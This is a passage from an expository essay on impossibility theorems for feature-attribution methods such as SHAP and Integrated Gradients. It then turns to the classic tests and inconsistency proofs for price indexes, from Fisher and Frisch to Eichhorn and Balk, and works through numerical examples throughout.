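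The scores still correctly measure the effect of returning t to 0, which lowers the output of the straight and peaked models by 1 and raises the output of the dipped model by 1. In a one-feature model, then, a complete method agrees exactly with the effect of a full reset. It can be badly wrong about a small change because completeness depends only on the outputs at the baseline and the input, and the model can do anything in between. IG gives the peaked model a score of 1 by averaging a slope of 4 over the first half of the line and a slope of −2 over the second, although the model's slope is never 1.

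### The theorem and its proof

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of an attribution as a hypothesis test. The user wants to decide between two descriptions of how the output depends on feature j within a distance δ of the input, while the other features stay fixed. Call the descriptions g₀ and g₁. For example, g₀ might be a rising line and g₁ a falling one. The user sees only the attribution and applies some rule that converts it into a probability of rejecting g₀. Two numbers measure how well the rule works:

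- Specificity is the lowest probability of correctly keeping g₀, across all models that follow g₀ near the input.
- Sensitivity is the lowest probability of correctly rejecting g₀, across all models that follow g₁ near the input.

A perfect rule scores 1 on both. A coin toss scores ½ on both, and a user who always keeps g₀ has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. For any rule that ignores the attribution, the two numbers add up to exactly 1. The theorem states that, for every complete and linear method and every possible rule,

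specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Linearity here is weaker than the usual axiom. It applies only to models that are sums of one-feature functions, and it requires each feature to get the same score as if its own function were the whole model. IG and the marginal version of SHAP both satisfy it. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP, but it would need a different proof.

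The theorem assumes that the baseline reaches outside the neighbourhood of interest. A single baseline must differ from the input by more than δ in feature j, as a black image usually does. If the baseline is the training data, one example outside the neighbourhood is enough. The theorem also assumes that the model class is rich enough to include functions that follow g₀ or g₁ near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition. The methods do recover the behaviour of linear models, which don't meet it.

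The proof starts with models that depend only on feature j. Linearity and completeness give every other feature a score of zero, and j's score is the model's output at the input minus its average output over the baseline. We can keep the model fixed inside the neighbourhood and change the slopes of its linear pieces outside it until the average baseline output gives j whatever score we want, which is how the dipped model is made from the straight one. Any local behaviour is therefore compatible with any score.

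Suppose one model follows g₀ near the input, another follows g₁, and both are adjusted so that every feature scores zero. The user sees the same attribution for both, and so rejects g₀ with the same probability p. The specificity is at most 1 − p and the sensitivity is at most p, so their sum is at most 1.

The most natural rule does even worse than this, and in the worst case it does worse than a coin toss. The rule keeps the hypothesis "rising" when the score is positive and rejects it otherwise. The dipped model rises at the input but has a negative score, so the specificity is 0. The peaked model falls at the input but has a positive score, so the sensitivity is also 0.

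Bilodeau and colleagues use the term "end-task" for the specific question a user wants an attribution to answer. They apply the theorem to two common end-tasks. In recourse, the user asks whether raising or lowering a feature would improve the outcome, as when a loan applicant wonders whether a higher credit score would help. In detecting spurious features, the user asks whether the output depends on something it shouldn't, such as a watermark on an X-ray. For both end-tasks, complete and linear methods do no better than guessing in the worst case.

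They also cite a 2021 study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The theorem doesn't quite cover this case, because a criterion is either applied or not, and the proof needs a feature that can take more than a few values. But the inference is unsafe for on-off features too. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is on, and 0 otherwise. With both features on and a baseline of (0, 0), each feature adds 1 to the output if it is switched on first and subtracts 1 if it is switched on second, so both Shapley values are zero. Yet switching off either feature would raise the output from 0 to 1.

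### When the gradient does better

For sufficiently local questions, the plain gradient can be more reliable than SHAP and IG, which many people regard as improvements on it, partly because it violates completeness. Bilodeau and colleagues consider the task of distinguishing models whose output hardly changes within δ of the input from models whose output changes noticeably. They argue that the gradient always succeeds when δ is small enough. Complete and linear methods still fail, because they depend on the model's behaviour at the baseline however small δ is.

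The argument for the gradient needs an extra condition. The proposition fixes one δ for all models, but in the proof δ depends on the model. A piecewise-linear model can be flat right next to the input and steep farther away within δ, and the gradient at the input would not reflect the steep part.

A limit on curvature fixes the problem. For example, suppose one-feature models have second derivatives that never exceed 2 in size, and δ = 0.2. The gradient then perfectly separates models whose output changes by at most 0.08 within that distance from models whose output changes by more than 0.16, because the first group all have gradients of at most 0.6 in size and the second all have steeper ones.

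A complete method's score for a feature does not determine how the model's output responds when that feature moves away from its input value. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the models f(t) = 0 and f(t) = t − t² both get a score of zero, because each has the same output at both points. When t rises from 1 to 1.2, the first model's output stays the same, while the second's falls by 0.24. Their gradients at the input are 0 and −1.

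### How often the sign is wrong

The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues add a result about averages. They consider the models f(x) = axⁿ − x at the input x = 1, with n fixed and at least 2, and draw the coefficient a from a standard normal distribution. The user relies on the sign of the score to tell whether the output rises or falls at that input. They find that the sign is wrong with a probability between 25% and 50% if the average of Xⁿ over the baseline distribution is between ½ and 1.

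For example, let n = 2 and a = 1, so the model is x² − x. Its slope at the input is +1. Suppose the baseline values have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75. The average baseline output is then 0.75 and the output at the input is 0, so completeness requires a score of −0.75.

In general, the slope is positive when a is greater than 1/n, but the score is positive only when a is greater than 1/(1 − E[Xⁿ]), which is more than 2. The signs disagree for every a in between, and this range always includes the values from ½ to 2, which a standard normal variable takes about 29% of the time. The probability of disagreement can't reach 50%, because the signs disagree only for positive values of a.

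The calculation assumes that the baseline has a mean of zero, although the proposition omits this condition. Without this condition, errors can be rare. A single baseline of 0.9 with n = 2 meets the stated condition, since 0.9² = 0.81, but the score has the wrong sign for only about 1% of the models. With the baseline so close to the input, the score behaves almost like a gradient. The result therefore shows that errors can be common for one artificial distribution of models when the baseline is far from the input, but it doesn't give an error rate for trained networks.

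### Different games with the same Shapley value

SHAP users often care less about the exact scores than about how the scores rank the features. In *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (July 2026) show that the Shapley value can be unreliable for ranking too, and they blame linearity.

A game with n players assigns a number to each of the 2ⁿ possible groups of players, including the empty group. The Shapley value turns these numbers into n scores, one per player. Because this calculation is linear, the games whose scores are all zero form a space, called the null space. It has 2ⁿ − n dimensions. With ten features as players, a game has 1,024 numbers and the null space has 1,014 dimensions. Adding any nonzero game from the null space to another game changes that game but not its Shapley values.

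The null space is generated by a simple set of games. For each set T of two or more players, there is a game in which a group earns 1 if it contains exactly one member of T, and 0 otherwise. As in Shapley's proof, players outside T get zero and members of T get equal scores. The group of all players earns 0, so these equal scores add up to zero and must each be zero. The smallest example is the model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is on. The only other game needed to generate the null space is the one in which every group earns the same amount.

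To judge a ranking, Li and colleagues add the features in ranked order, record the output after each addition, and sum these outputs. The best order has the highest sum because it raises the output as early as possible. In the next table, the original game has three features that contribute 3, 2 and 1 independently. The changed game adds 2 to the output whenever exactly one of features 1 and 2 is present.

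| Features present | Original game | Changed game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 5 |
| All three | 6 | 6 |

The Shapley values are (3, 2, 1) in both games, so both give the ranking 1, 2, 3. This is the best order in the original game. In the changed game, feature 2 adds nothing once feature 1 is present. The ranking then produces outputs of 5, 5 and 6, which sum to 16, while the order 1, 3, 2 produces 5, 6 and 6, which sum to 17.

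Li and colleagues prove a general version for three or more players. They divide all possible orders into at least two classes and show that, for any game and any of these classes, the game can be changed so that every best order is in that class while the Shapley values stay the same. They also give two four-player games where the Shapley ranking is the best possible for each game but the worst possible for their sum.

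They propose giving up linearity, and completeness with it. They find the additive game (a constant plus one score per player) closest to the real game across all groups, using measures of closeness that make the result nonlinear. But linearity is only part of the problem, because any list of n scores loses information about the game. In the changed game above, these nonlinear methods also return (3, 2, 1), so they produce the same inferior ranking.

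Giving up linearity doesn't avoid the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues either, which Li and colleagues attribute to the same null space. The models in that proof depend on one feature, so the dummy axiom and completeness alone give that feature the whole difference from the baseline. The nonlinear methods do the same. They give the straight and peaked models the same attributions because they use the model's output only with each feature set to its input or baseline value, and the two models have equal outputs at those points.

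### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, May 2026) proves a theorem about a different problem. When features are strongly correlated, or collinear, training can produce many models that predict about equally well but rely on different features. As an extreme case, suppose two columns of a dataset, x₁ and x₂, are exact copies. A model that uses only x₁ and another that uses only x₂ can then make identical predictions on the data, and SHAP with a marginal baseline correctly gives all the credit to x₁ in the first model and to x₂ in the second.

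The theorem concerns rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, such as the average size of their SHAP scores across many inputs. It considers three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts j above k whenever the model's score for j is higher than its score for k.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

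The theorem shows that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if, for each pair of features j and k in a correlated group, j scores higher in one possible model and k scores higher in another. A complete ranking must order the pair, say j above k. A stable ranking must keep that order for every model, so it is unfaithful to any model in which k scores higher.

Caraker and colleagues note in a footnote that "complete" here is unrelated to the completeness axiom. "Faithful" also has a narrower meaning than usual. It describes whether the ranking matches the attribution scores, so a ranking can count as faithful even if those scores misdescribe the model's behaviour.

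The theorem therefore isn't evidence that SHAP misrepresents any particular model. In the example with copied columns, SHAP describes both models correctly, and its rankings differ because the models differ. The theorem matters when someone uses one model's attribution to draw conclusions about the data, or expects the conclusions to still hold after retraining.

Caraker and colleagues found this kind of instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. They show that retraining reverses the order of two perfectly interchangeable features half the time, and the order of one pair in a breast cancer dataset reversed 48% of the time. In simulated data with correlations from 0.5 to 0.9, the order of correlated features reversed much less often, in 16% to 19% of comparisons.

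They recommend averaging the scores of many separately trained models and reporting ties between features that the average can't separate. In the simulations, averaging over 25 models reduced the reversals to 3–4%. The average describes what models of this kind tend to use. But a lender explaining a refusal has to describe the one model that made the decision, and the average could give the wrong reasons.

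### Contradictory requirements and unanswered questions

In their introduction, Caraker and colleagues describe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist. This is a mistake, because SHAP and IG satisfy both axioms, which is why the theorem applies to them. The theorem shows that methods can satisfy the axioms without answering the user's question. We therefore need either more information about the model or a method designed for the question, whereas a contradiction between the axioms would have required us to drop one.

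Some of the other impossibility theorems do involve contradictions. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) found an early one between completeness and weak dependence, in models made of linear pieces. Their completeness is broader than the usual axiom and requires only that some fixed formula can recover the model's output from the scores and the input. Weak dependence requires the scores to stay the same throughout each region where the model is linear. The gradient satisfies weak dependence because it equals the model's weights in that region.

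The two requirements conflict because a linear piece with n features has n weights and a constant term (the bias), and n scores that vary continuously with these n + 1 numbers can't in general encode them all. For example, if the score is the gradient, the functions t and max(0, t − 1) both have a score of 1 at t = 3, but their outputs are 3 and 2, so no formula can recover both outputs from the score and the input. The conflict disappears in ReLU networks without biases.

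IG satisfies completeness but not weak dependence, which sometimes produces odd results. Srinivas and Fleuret use a model that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are greater than 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives (2.5, 3.5) at the input (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). It ranks x₂ first at (1.5, 1.5) and x₁ first at (4, 4), although the model's weights are 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂ at both inputs. Srinivas and Fleuret resolve the conflict between the two properties by scoring the network's biases as well as its features. For max(0, t − 1) at t = 3, the feature gets 3 and the bias gets −1, which add up to the output of 2.

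Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that two other requirements, recourse and robustness, conflict. Recourse requires the attribution to point towards a change that would give the user a good enough outcome, if such a change is within reach. Robustness requires that small changes in the input don't cause jumps in the attribution, so that similar people get similar advice. Neither is among the usual axioms for SHAP or IG. The proof shows that, under mild conditions and for any measure of the outcome that depends only on the model's outputs, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can meet both requirements.

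One of their examples is a website that checks whether a profile picture has enough contrast. Its model is f(x) = x², where x is the difference in brightness between the person and the background. Suppose the site accepts pictures with f(x) ≥ 1 and the user can change x by at most 1. At x = 0.1, the user can succeed only by increasing x to at least 1, and at x = −0.1, only by decreasing it to −1 or below. A useful score must therefore be positive just above zero and negative just below it. A continuous score would then have to be zero at x = 0, but a useful score can't be zero there because the user can succeed by moving in either direction. Fokkema and colleagues suggest allowing several attributions for one input, so the user could be told that either direction works.

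Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove a limit that doesn't involve a contradiction. They show that eight methods, including LIME, the gradient, IG and a version of SHAP, fit a linear model to the original model. The methods differ in the neighbourhood where they fit it and in how they measure the error. For example, the gradient's neighbourhood is extremely small, while IG's extends to the baseline.

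Han and colleagues' "no free lunch" theorem states that an explanation that fits the model well in one neighbourhood must fit badly in another, unless the explanation can reproduce the whole model. If even the best linear explanation has an error of at least d somewhere, then so does every other linear explanation, and we can choose a neighbourhood that includes the point where the error occurs. Han and colleagues conclude that users should choose the neighbourhood before the method. The theorem doesn't show that the bad neighbourhood is one the user cares about. Bilodeau and colleagues go further, with counterexamples in which the explanation fails right around the input.

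| Theorem | What it assumes | Models covered | What the scores cannot settle | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and Fleuret | Broad completeness; constant scores within each linear region | Piecewise-linear models, with exceptions such as networks without biases | The output and the local weights together | Give scores to biases too |
| Fokkema and colleagues | Useful directions for change; no jumps between similar inputs | Some continuous models, including quadratic ones | Which change would help each user | Allow several attributions, or restrict the models |
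| Han and colleagues | An explanation fitted to one neighbourhood | Models that the explanation cannot fully reproduce | Behaviour in every other neighbourhood | Choose the neighbourhood first |
| Bilodeau and colleagues | Completeness; linearity for sums of one-feature functions | Classes that include suitable piecewise-linear functions | The response to small changes near the input | Define the end-task and query the model |
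| Li and colleagues | The Shapley value's axioms, including linearity | Games with three or more players | Which order of features raises the output fastest | Nonlinear methods, which help in some cases |
| Caraker and colleagues | A ranking that is faithful, stable and without ties | Sets of models that rank correlated features differently | Which of two correlated features matters more across all the models | Average over models and allow ties |

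### Do trained models resemble the counterexamples?

The main objection to the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is that it allows any model in the class, however strange. Training doesn't select models to mislead users. A rule such as "positive score means rising" could be right for nearly every trained network and still have a specificity and sensitivity of zero, because one exception of each kind is enough to reduce both to zero.

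Bilodeau and colleagues respond that statisticians judge hypothesis tests by the same standard. A test with a 5% false-positive limit must stay within that limit for every distribution the null hypothesis allows, not only for typical ones. This is a good reason to demand a guarantee when the stakes are high, but it doesn't show that a user without one will usually be wrong.

They also point out that their proof produces uncountably many counterexamples. This isn't strong evidence that counterexamples are common, because an uncountable set can have a probability of zero. A line across a square contains uncountably many points, but a point chosen at random from the square has zero probability of landing on it. Their result about axⁿ − x is more relevant because it gives a probability, but it covers only an artificial family of models. They acknowledge that, under their theory, training could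 still add structure that makes the scores informative, so they test trained networks.

Without a limit on how steep the model can be, every score is uninformative. Adding a limit makes some scores informative, but it isn't enough to defeat the theorem. In the one-feature case with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, a score of 1 is very informative if the slope never exceeds 1 in size, because the output can rise by 1 over that distance only if the model climbs at full slope all the way. But we can't infer the direction from a score of 0, since the model could have risen and then fallen, or fallen and then risen. The worst-case bound still holds because of scores like 0.

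A limit on curvature helps more. If the second derivative never exceeds M in size, the earlier bound for IG puts the slope at the input within M/2 of the score. With M = 1 and a score of 1, the slope is between 0.5 and 1.5, so the user can be sure that increasing the feature slightly raises the output. The limit also rules out the peaked model, which has a sharp corner. But the limit has to come from studying the model, since neither completeness nor linearity restricts its curvature. A user who can run the model could instead change the feature slightly and see how the output changes.

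Li and colleagues offer some evidence from trained models, though about rankings, not slopes. They trained a small model of five decision trees on each of 12 datasets and compared six nonlinear methods with 11 linear ones, including the Shapley value. The best nonlinear method produced better rankings than the best linear method on ten datasets. The margin was tiny on a credit dataset (3.38 against 3.37, using the summed outputs described earlier) and large on a letter-recognition dataset (2.59 against 1.85). Choosing the best of several methods after seeing the results makes both groups look better than they would in practice. Still, linear methods lost useful information on some models that weren't built as counterexamples, and almost none on others.

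## Why can no price index pass every test?

Economists proved impossibility theorems about price indexes long before anyone attributed a model's output to its features. A price index is one number that summarises the change in many prices between two periods. If every price rises by 3%, the index should be 1.03. But prices seldom all change by the same percentage, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each one.

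The oldest method prices the same basket of goods in both periods. Diewert (1988), in *The Early History of Price Index Research*, traces it to William Fleetwood, who in 1707 priced a basket of wheat, beer and cloth to compare what money was worth to an Oxford student then and in 1460. In 1780 the Massachusetts legislature used a basket of corn, beef, wool and leather to protect soldiers' pay from wartime inflation. The method works well while people keep buying the same things. Once their purchases change, the old and new baskets usually give different figures for the change in prices.

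### Five answers to one question

Suppose a household buys only tea and coffee. In period 0 each costs 1 per unit, and the household buys 10 units of each. In period 1 tea costs 2 and coffee still costs 1, and the household buys 4 units of tea and 10 of coffee. Its spending falls from 20 to 18.

Let p⁰ and q⁰ be the lists of prices and quantities in period 0, and p¹ and q¹ those in period 1. The cost of basket q at prices p is p·q = Σpᵢqᵢ, and sᵢ is the share of spending that goes to good i.

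| Index | Formula | Tea and coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | p¹·q⁰ / p⁰·q⁰ | 30/20 = 1.500 |
| Paasche | p¹·q¹ / p⁰·q¹ | 18/14 = 1.286 |
| Fisher | √(Laspeyres × Paasche) | √(1.500 × 1.286) = 1.389 |
| Törnqvist | Π (pᵢ¹/pᵢ⁰)^((sᵢ⁰ + sᵢ¹)/2) | 2^0.472 = 1.387 |
| Walsh | Σpᵢ¹√(qᵢ⁰qᵢ¹) / Σpᵢ⁰√(qᵢ⁰qᵢ¹) | 22.649/16.325 = 1.387 |

The Laspeyres index prices the earlier basket, which contains more tea, so it shows the larger rise. The Paasche index prices the later basket. The other three are compromises between these two. Fisher averages the two results, Törnqvist averages the spending shares (tea's share falls from 50% to 44.4%), and Walsh averages the quantities, then prices the resulting basket of 6.32 units of tea and 10 of coffee.

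### Seven tests

"Test" in index-number theory means what "axiom" means in the literature on attributions. A formula passes a test only if it has the required property for all prices and quantities. P₀₁ is short for P(p⁰, p¹, q⁰, q¹), the price index from period 0 to period 1. V is total spending, and Q is a quantity index, which summarises how much quantities changed.

- Identity: if no price changes, the index is 1, even if people buy different quantities. P(p, p, q⁰, q¹) = 1.
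- Proportionality: if every price is multiplied by λ, the index is λ. P(p, λp, q⁰, q¹) = λ.
- Units: the index stays the same if a good's price is per kilogram instead of per pound. Replacing pᵢ with λᵢpᵢ and qᵢ with qᵢ/λᵢ in both periods leaves P unchanged.
- Time reversal: the index from period 1 back to period 0 undoes the index from 0 to 1. P₀₁ × P₁₀ = 1.
- Product: the price index times a quantity index equals the change in spending. P₀₁ × Q₀₁ = V₁/V₀.
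- Factor reversal: the product test holds when Q is the same formula as P with prices and quantities swapped. P(p⁰, p¹, q⁰, q¹) × P(q⁰, q¹, p⁰, p¹) = V₁/V₀.
- Circularity: the direct index over two periods equals the product of the two steps. P₀₂ = P₀₁ × P₁₂.

Several of these tests began as objections to rival formulas. Balk (2008), in *Axioms, Tests, and Indices*, credits the identity test to Étienne Laspeyres in 1871, and the time reversal and units tests to Pierson in 1896. According to Diewert (2021), in *The Axiomatic or Test Approach to Index Number Theory*, Laspeyres wanted to discredit an index that compared the average price paid per unit. Suppose tea costs 2 and coffee costs 1 in both periods, and a household buys 10 units of coffee each time but increases its tea purchases from 4 units to 16. The average price paid rises from 1.29 to 1.62 although no price has changed. Pierson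 was so dismayed by how many common formulas failed time reversal that he proposed abandoning index numbers altogether.

Laspeyres's own index fails that test. From period 0 to 1, it is 1.500. From period 1 back to 0, the starting basket is 4 of tea and 10 of coffee. The cost of that basket falls from 18 to 14, so the index is 0.778. The two indexes multiply to 1.167.

The product test is much weaker than factor reversal, though the two look similar. Frisch (1930) pointed out in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions Regarding the Form of an Index Number* that the product test places no restriction on P by itself, since anyone can define Q as the change in spending divided by P. It restricts P only when Q must also be a reasonable quantity index, for instance by equalling 1 when no quantity changes. Factor reversal restricts P without any such added condition. The Laspeyres index fails it because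 its price index of 1.5 times its quantity index of 14/20 = 0.7 is 1.05, whereas spending changed by a factor of 0.9. The Fisher index passes because its quantity index, 0.648, multiplied by its price index gives exactly 0.9.

### Irving Fisher's ideal formula

Irving Fisher, a Yale economist, turned these scattered objections into a method for choosing a formula. According to Cruz e Silva and Almeida's *The Making of Index Numbers in the Early 1920s*, he reviewed a book by Correa Walsh in 1902 and rejected Walsh's view that the purpose of an index does not affect how it should be measured. By December 1920 he had come round to Walsh's position, and at a meeting of the American Statistical Association he argued for one formula for all purposes. In 1922 he expanded the argument into a book, *The Making of Index Numbers*.

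Fisher recognised about a dozen tests but gave most weight to time reversal and factor reversal. Few formulas passed both, and he chose the simplest of them as the "ideal" index. He repaired formulas that failed time reversal by dividing the forward index by the backward one and taking the square root. For the Laspeyres index this gives √(1.500/0.778) = 1.389, the Fisher index. Diewert notes that Walsh had published this procedure first and that Fisher did not mention Walsh in his remarks on its history.

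Wesley Mitchell and Warren Persons discussed Fisher's paper at the meeting. They did not object to the formula, but they doubted that any formula could be best for every purpose, or that passing tests was enough to show that one was.

### When prices return to where they started

The ideal index fails circularity. Suppose that in period 2 the price of tea returns to 1, coffee is still at 1, and the household buys 16 of tea and 10 of coffee. Prices are the same as in period 0, so the direct Fisher index from period 0 to 2 is 1. But the index is 1.389 from period 0 to 1 and 0.694 from period 1 to 2, and these multiply to 0.964. Someone who multiplied the two steps would conclude that prices had fallen by 3.6%.

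The reason is that the rise and the fall in the price of tea get different weights. When prices return to their starting values, the basket of period 1 cancels out of the calculation and leaves

(P₀₁ × P₁₂)² = (p¹·q⁰/p⁰·q⁰) ÷ (p¹·q²/p⁰·q²) = 1.500/1.615

The first fraction measures the rise with the basket of period 0, and the second measures the fall with the basket of period 2, which contains more tea, so the fall counts for more. The other formulas also fail. Chaining the two steps gives 0.961 with Törnqvist or Walsh, 1.167 with Laspeyres and 0.796 with Paasche.

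The error remains even after the quantities also return to their original levels. If the household buys 10 of each in period 3 at unchanged prices, the last step is 1 by the identity test, so the chained index stays at 0.964 even though all prices and quantities are the same as in period 0. Walsh proposed a separate test that rules this out. After ten such cycles, the chained Fisher index would be 0.69, a 31% fall, even though prices were back at their original levels. This gap between a chained index and the direct comparison is called chain drift.

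Comparing every period directly with period 0 avoids the drift but creates a different problem, which Diewert credits Peter Hill with pointing out. If the price of tea had stayed at 2 in period 2 while the household's tea purchases still rose to 16, the direct Fisher index would be 1.389 for period 1 and 1.557 for period 2. Dividing the second by the first gives 12% inflation between the two periods, although no price changed.

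Irving Fisher knew that his formula failed circularity but did not think it mattered much. He calculated every pairwise comparison for 36 commodities over six years and found the effect of changing the base year "trifling". In 1923 Francis Edgeworth explained why the effect was so small. The Laspeyres and Fisher indexes satisfy circularity to the first order, so as changes in prices and quantities get smaller, the error shrinks faster than they do. If the price of tea goes from 1 to 1.1 and back, and the household's purchases of it go from 10 to 9.4 to 10.6, every change is a tenth of its former size. The chained Fisher index then ends at 0.9993 instead of 1, an error about a fiftieth as large as before.

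### Why there is no price level

Circularity would be easy to satisfy if each period had a price level, a number c(p) that depended only on that period's prices. The index between two periods would be the ratio of their price levels, and the product of two steps would always equal the direct comparison. The natural way to define a price level is to split spending into a price level times a quantity level:

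c(p) × f(q) = Σpᵢqᵢ

Wolfgang Eichhorn proved that no such functions exist when there is more than one good. In Diewert's short proof, there are N goods, a is the value of c(p) when every price is 1, and b is the value of f(q) when every quantity is 1.

1. Set every price to 1. Spending is then Σqᵢ, so f(q) = Σqᵢ/a.
2. Set every quantity to 1. Spending is then Σpᵢ, so c(p) = Σpᵢ/b.
3. Set all prices and quantities to 1. Spending is N, so ab = N.

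Spending would therefore always equal Σpᵢ × Σqᵢ/N. In period 1 of the example, this gives 3 × 14/2 = 21, but the household spent 18.

The contradiction already appears in the five indexes. When tea doubles in price, the cost of the basket of 10 and 10 rises by 50%, and the cost of the basket of 4 and 10 rises by 28.6%. If spending were a price level times a quantity level, the quantity level would cancel from each comparison, and both costs would rise by the same percentage. The proof assumes that prices and quantities can vary independently. Economists who derive an index from the cost of living instead assume that purchases respond to prices, in which case suitable functions can exist.

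### What circularity requires

It is still possible to have a price level without a matching quantity level. Diewert proves that if an index passes circularity together with some weak conditions, it must be a geometric mean of the price ratios with weights that never change:

P₀₁ = Π (pᵢ¹/pᵢ⁰)^αᵢ

The αᵢ are positive constants that add up to 1. The other conditions are that the index passes the identity, proportionality and units tests, is positive, changes continuously, and rises when a later price rises.

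The proof begins by comparing every period with one fixed reference period. If f is the index from that reference period, circularity makes the index between periods 1 and 2 the ratio f(p², q²)/f(p¹, q¹). When prices are the same in both periods, the identity test requires this ratio to be 1 whatever the quantities are, so f cannot depend on quantities. These two substantive tests are therefore enough to make the index independent of the quantities people buy.

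The units test allows us to measure each good in units that make its first price 1, so the index depends only on the price ratios. Call it h. If prices change by the ratios x and then by the ratios y, circularity requires

h(x₁y₁, …, xₙyₙ) = h(x₁, …, xₙ) × h(y₁, …, yₙ)

The only positive continuous functions with this property are products of powers. Proportionality requires the exponents to add up to 1, and they must be positive because the index has to rise with later prices.

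With equal weights, a doubling in the price of tea raises such an index by 41%, whether the household spends half its budget on tea or almost nothing. Fixed weights do no harm if spending shares are stable, because the weights can be set equal to the shares, which gives the same result as the Törnqvist index. But if spending shares change over the years, no fixed set of weights will represent the whole period. In 1922 Irving Fisher guessed that only constant weights satisfy circularity perfectly. He saw this as a reason to give up the test, because comparing 1913 with 1914 calls for different weights from comparing 1913 with 1915. The formula comes from a 1926 paper in Russian by Konüs and Byushgens, which few economists could read until Diewert and Zelenyuk translated it in *On the problem of the purchasing power of money* (2023).

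Other formulas qualify if we relax one of the conditions. The Dutot index, a ratio of average prices, satisfies circularity and fails only the units test. It gives 3/2 = 1.5 for the tea and coffee prices. If the shop quotes tea in packs of ten, the prices of tea become 10 and 20, and the index becomes 21/11 = 1.91.

Another option is the Lowe index, which prices one fixed basket taken from outside the two periods. It passes circularity as long as the basket stays the same, but baskets go out of date, so Australia, the United Kingdom and many European Union countries replace theirs every year and chain the results. Diewert, following Balk, points out that the chained index then fails the identity test. In the example, using a basket of 10 and 10 units for the first step and 4 and 10 for the second gives 1.500 × 0.778 = 1.167, even though prices have returned to their starting point.

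### Frisch's theorem and a gap in it

Ragnar Frisch, a Norwegian economist, was the first to study systematically which forms of index can pass several of Irving Fisher's tests at once. His 1930 paper includes two tests not yet mentioned. The base test requires the measured change between two periods to be the same whichever third period serves as the base. The determinateness test requires that the index not become zero, infinite or undefined when a single price or quantity falls to zero.

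Frisch concluded that no index with partial derivatives can pass these two tests and the units test. He showed that the base and units tests together force the index to contain a factor (pᵢ¹/pᵢ⁰)^cᵢ for each good, multiplied by some function of the amounts spent on each good. If the price of tea falls to zero, its factor falls to zero and so does the index. A function of spending could cancel this, but it would make the index infinite when the quantity of tea falls to zero and its price does not.

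This argument works only if the exponents cᵢ are positive. Frisch had called that condition plausible for an average of prices, but he left it out of the theorem, which is false without it. The spending ratio V₁/V₀ has exponents of zero and passes all three tests. Its square root, √(V₁/V₀), also passes factor reversal. Both are absurd as price indexes. When tea doubles in price and coffee stays the same, √(V₁/V₀) is 0.949, which would mean that prices fell by 5%.

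Diewert writes that Frisch "tried to show" a conflict between these tests and factor reversal, and he credits Abraham Wald in 1937 and Paul Samuelson in 1974 with showing one between proportionality, circularity and factor reversal. Proportionality excludes formulas like √(V₁/V₀). Any two of the three tests are compatible:

| Test given up | A formula that passes the other two | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
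| Circularity | Fisher index | The steps multiply to 0.964 when prices return to their starting values |
| Proportionality | √(V₁/V₀) | The index is 1.14 between periods 0 and 2, although prices are the same |
| Factor reversal | Geometric mean with equal fixed weights | The price and quantity indexes multiply to 0.894, but spending changed by a factor of 0.9 |

Frisch admitted that his choice among the tests was a matter of taste. He felt "a great repugnance" towards any index that failed determinateness, because goods enter and leave the market, and he would rather have dropped the units test. He suggested an index whose price level is the product of the period's prices, each raised to the power of that good's share of spending in the period. For tea and coffee, the index is 1.361, but it falls to 1.197 if tea is counted in packs of ten. Most economists would find this dependence on units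 harder to accept than a failure of determinateness.

### Later proofs of inconsistency

In the following decades, economists dropped the technical assumptions and found that the conflict remained. In *Consistency of Fisher's Tests*, Swamy (1965) argued that index-number theory had no consistent set of rules for choosing a formula, and gave an example in which at least two of the standard rules conflict with economic theory.

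In *Fisher's Tests Revisited*, Eichhorn (1976) considerably weakened Irving Fisher's tests and dropped the requirement that the index be smooth or even continuous. Frisch's proof had relied on partial derivatives, so it did not cover indexes with kinks or jumps. Eichhorn proved that even the weakened tests are inconsistent together, although every proper subset of them is consistent. Removing any one test therefore ends the contradiction. There is no mathematical reason to remove one rather than another, and Diewert reports that economists never agreed on which to drop.

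Bert Balk, of Statistics Netherlands, proved an especially simple version in 1995. *An impossibility result*, part of a set of online notes on price indexes, states that no price index can satisfy identity, circularity and the product test if the quantity index must also satisfy the basic axioms. The tea and coffee prices are enough to prove this. By the first two steps of the circularity proof, the price index cannot depend on quantities. Suppose the household buys 10 of each in both periods. No quantity has changed, so the quantity index is 1, and the product test requires the price index to equal the change in spending, 30/20 = 1.5. If the household instead buys 4 of tea and 10 of coffee in both periods, the same reasoning requires 18/14 = 1.286. The prices are the same in both cases, so a price index that doesn't depend on quantities cannot have both values.

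Balk's theorem matters in practice because different tasks need different tests. A statistical office needs circularity to chain monthly changes, and the product test to separate growth in national spending into prices and quantities. An index suited to chaining can do badly at this separation. If the household buys 10 of each good in both periods, the geometric mean with equal weights gives a price ratio of 1.414, while spending rises by a factor of 1.5. Dividing 1.5 by 1.414 gives 1.06 for quantities, a 6% increase, although the household bought the same amounts.

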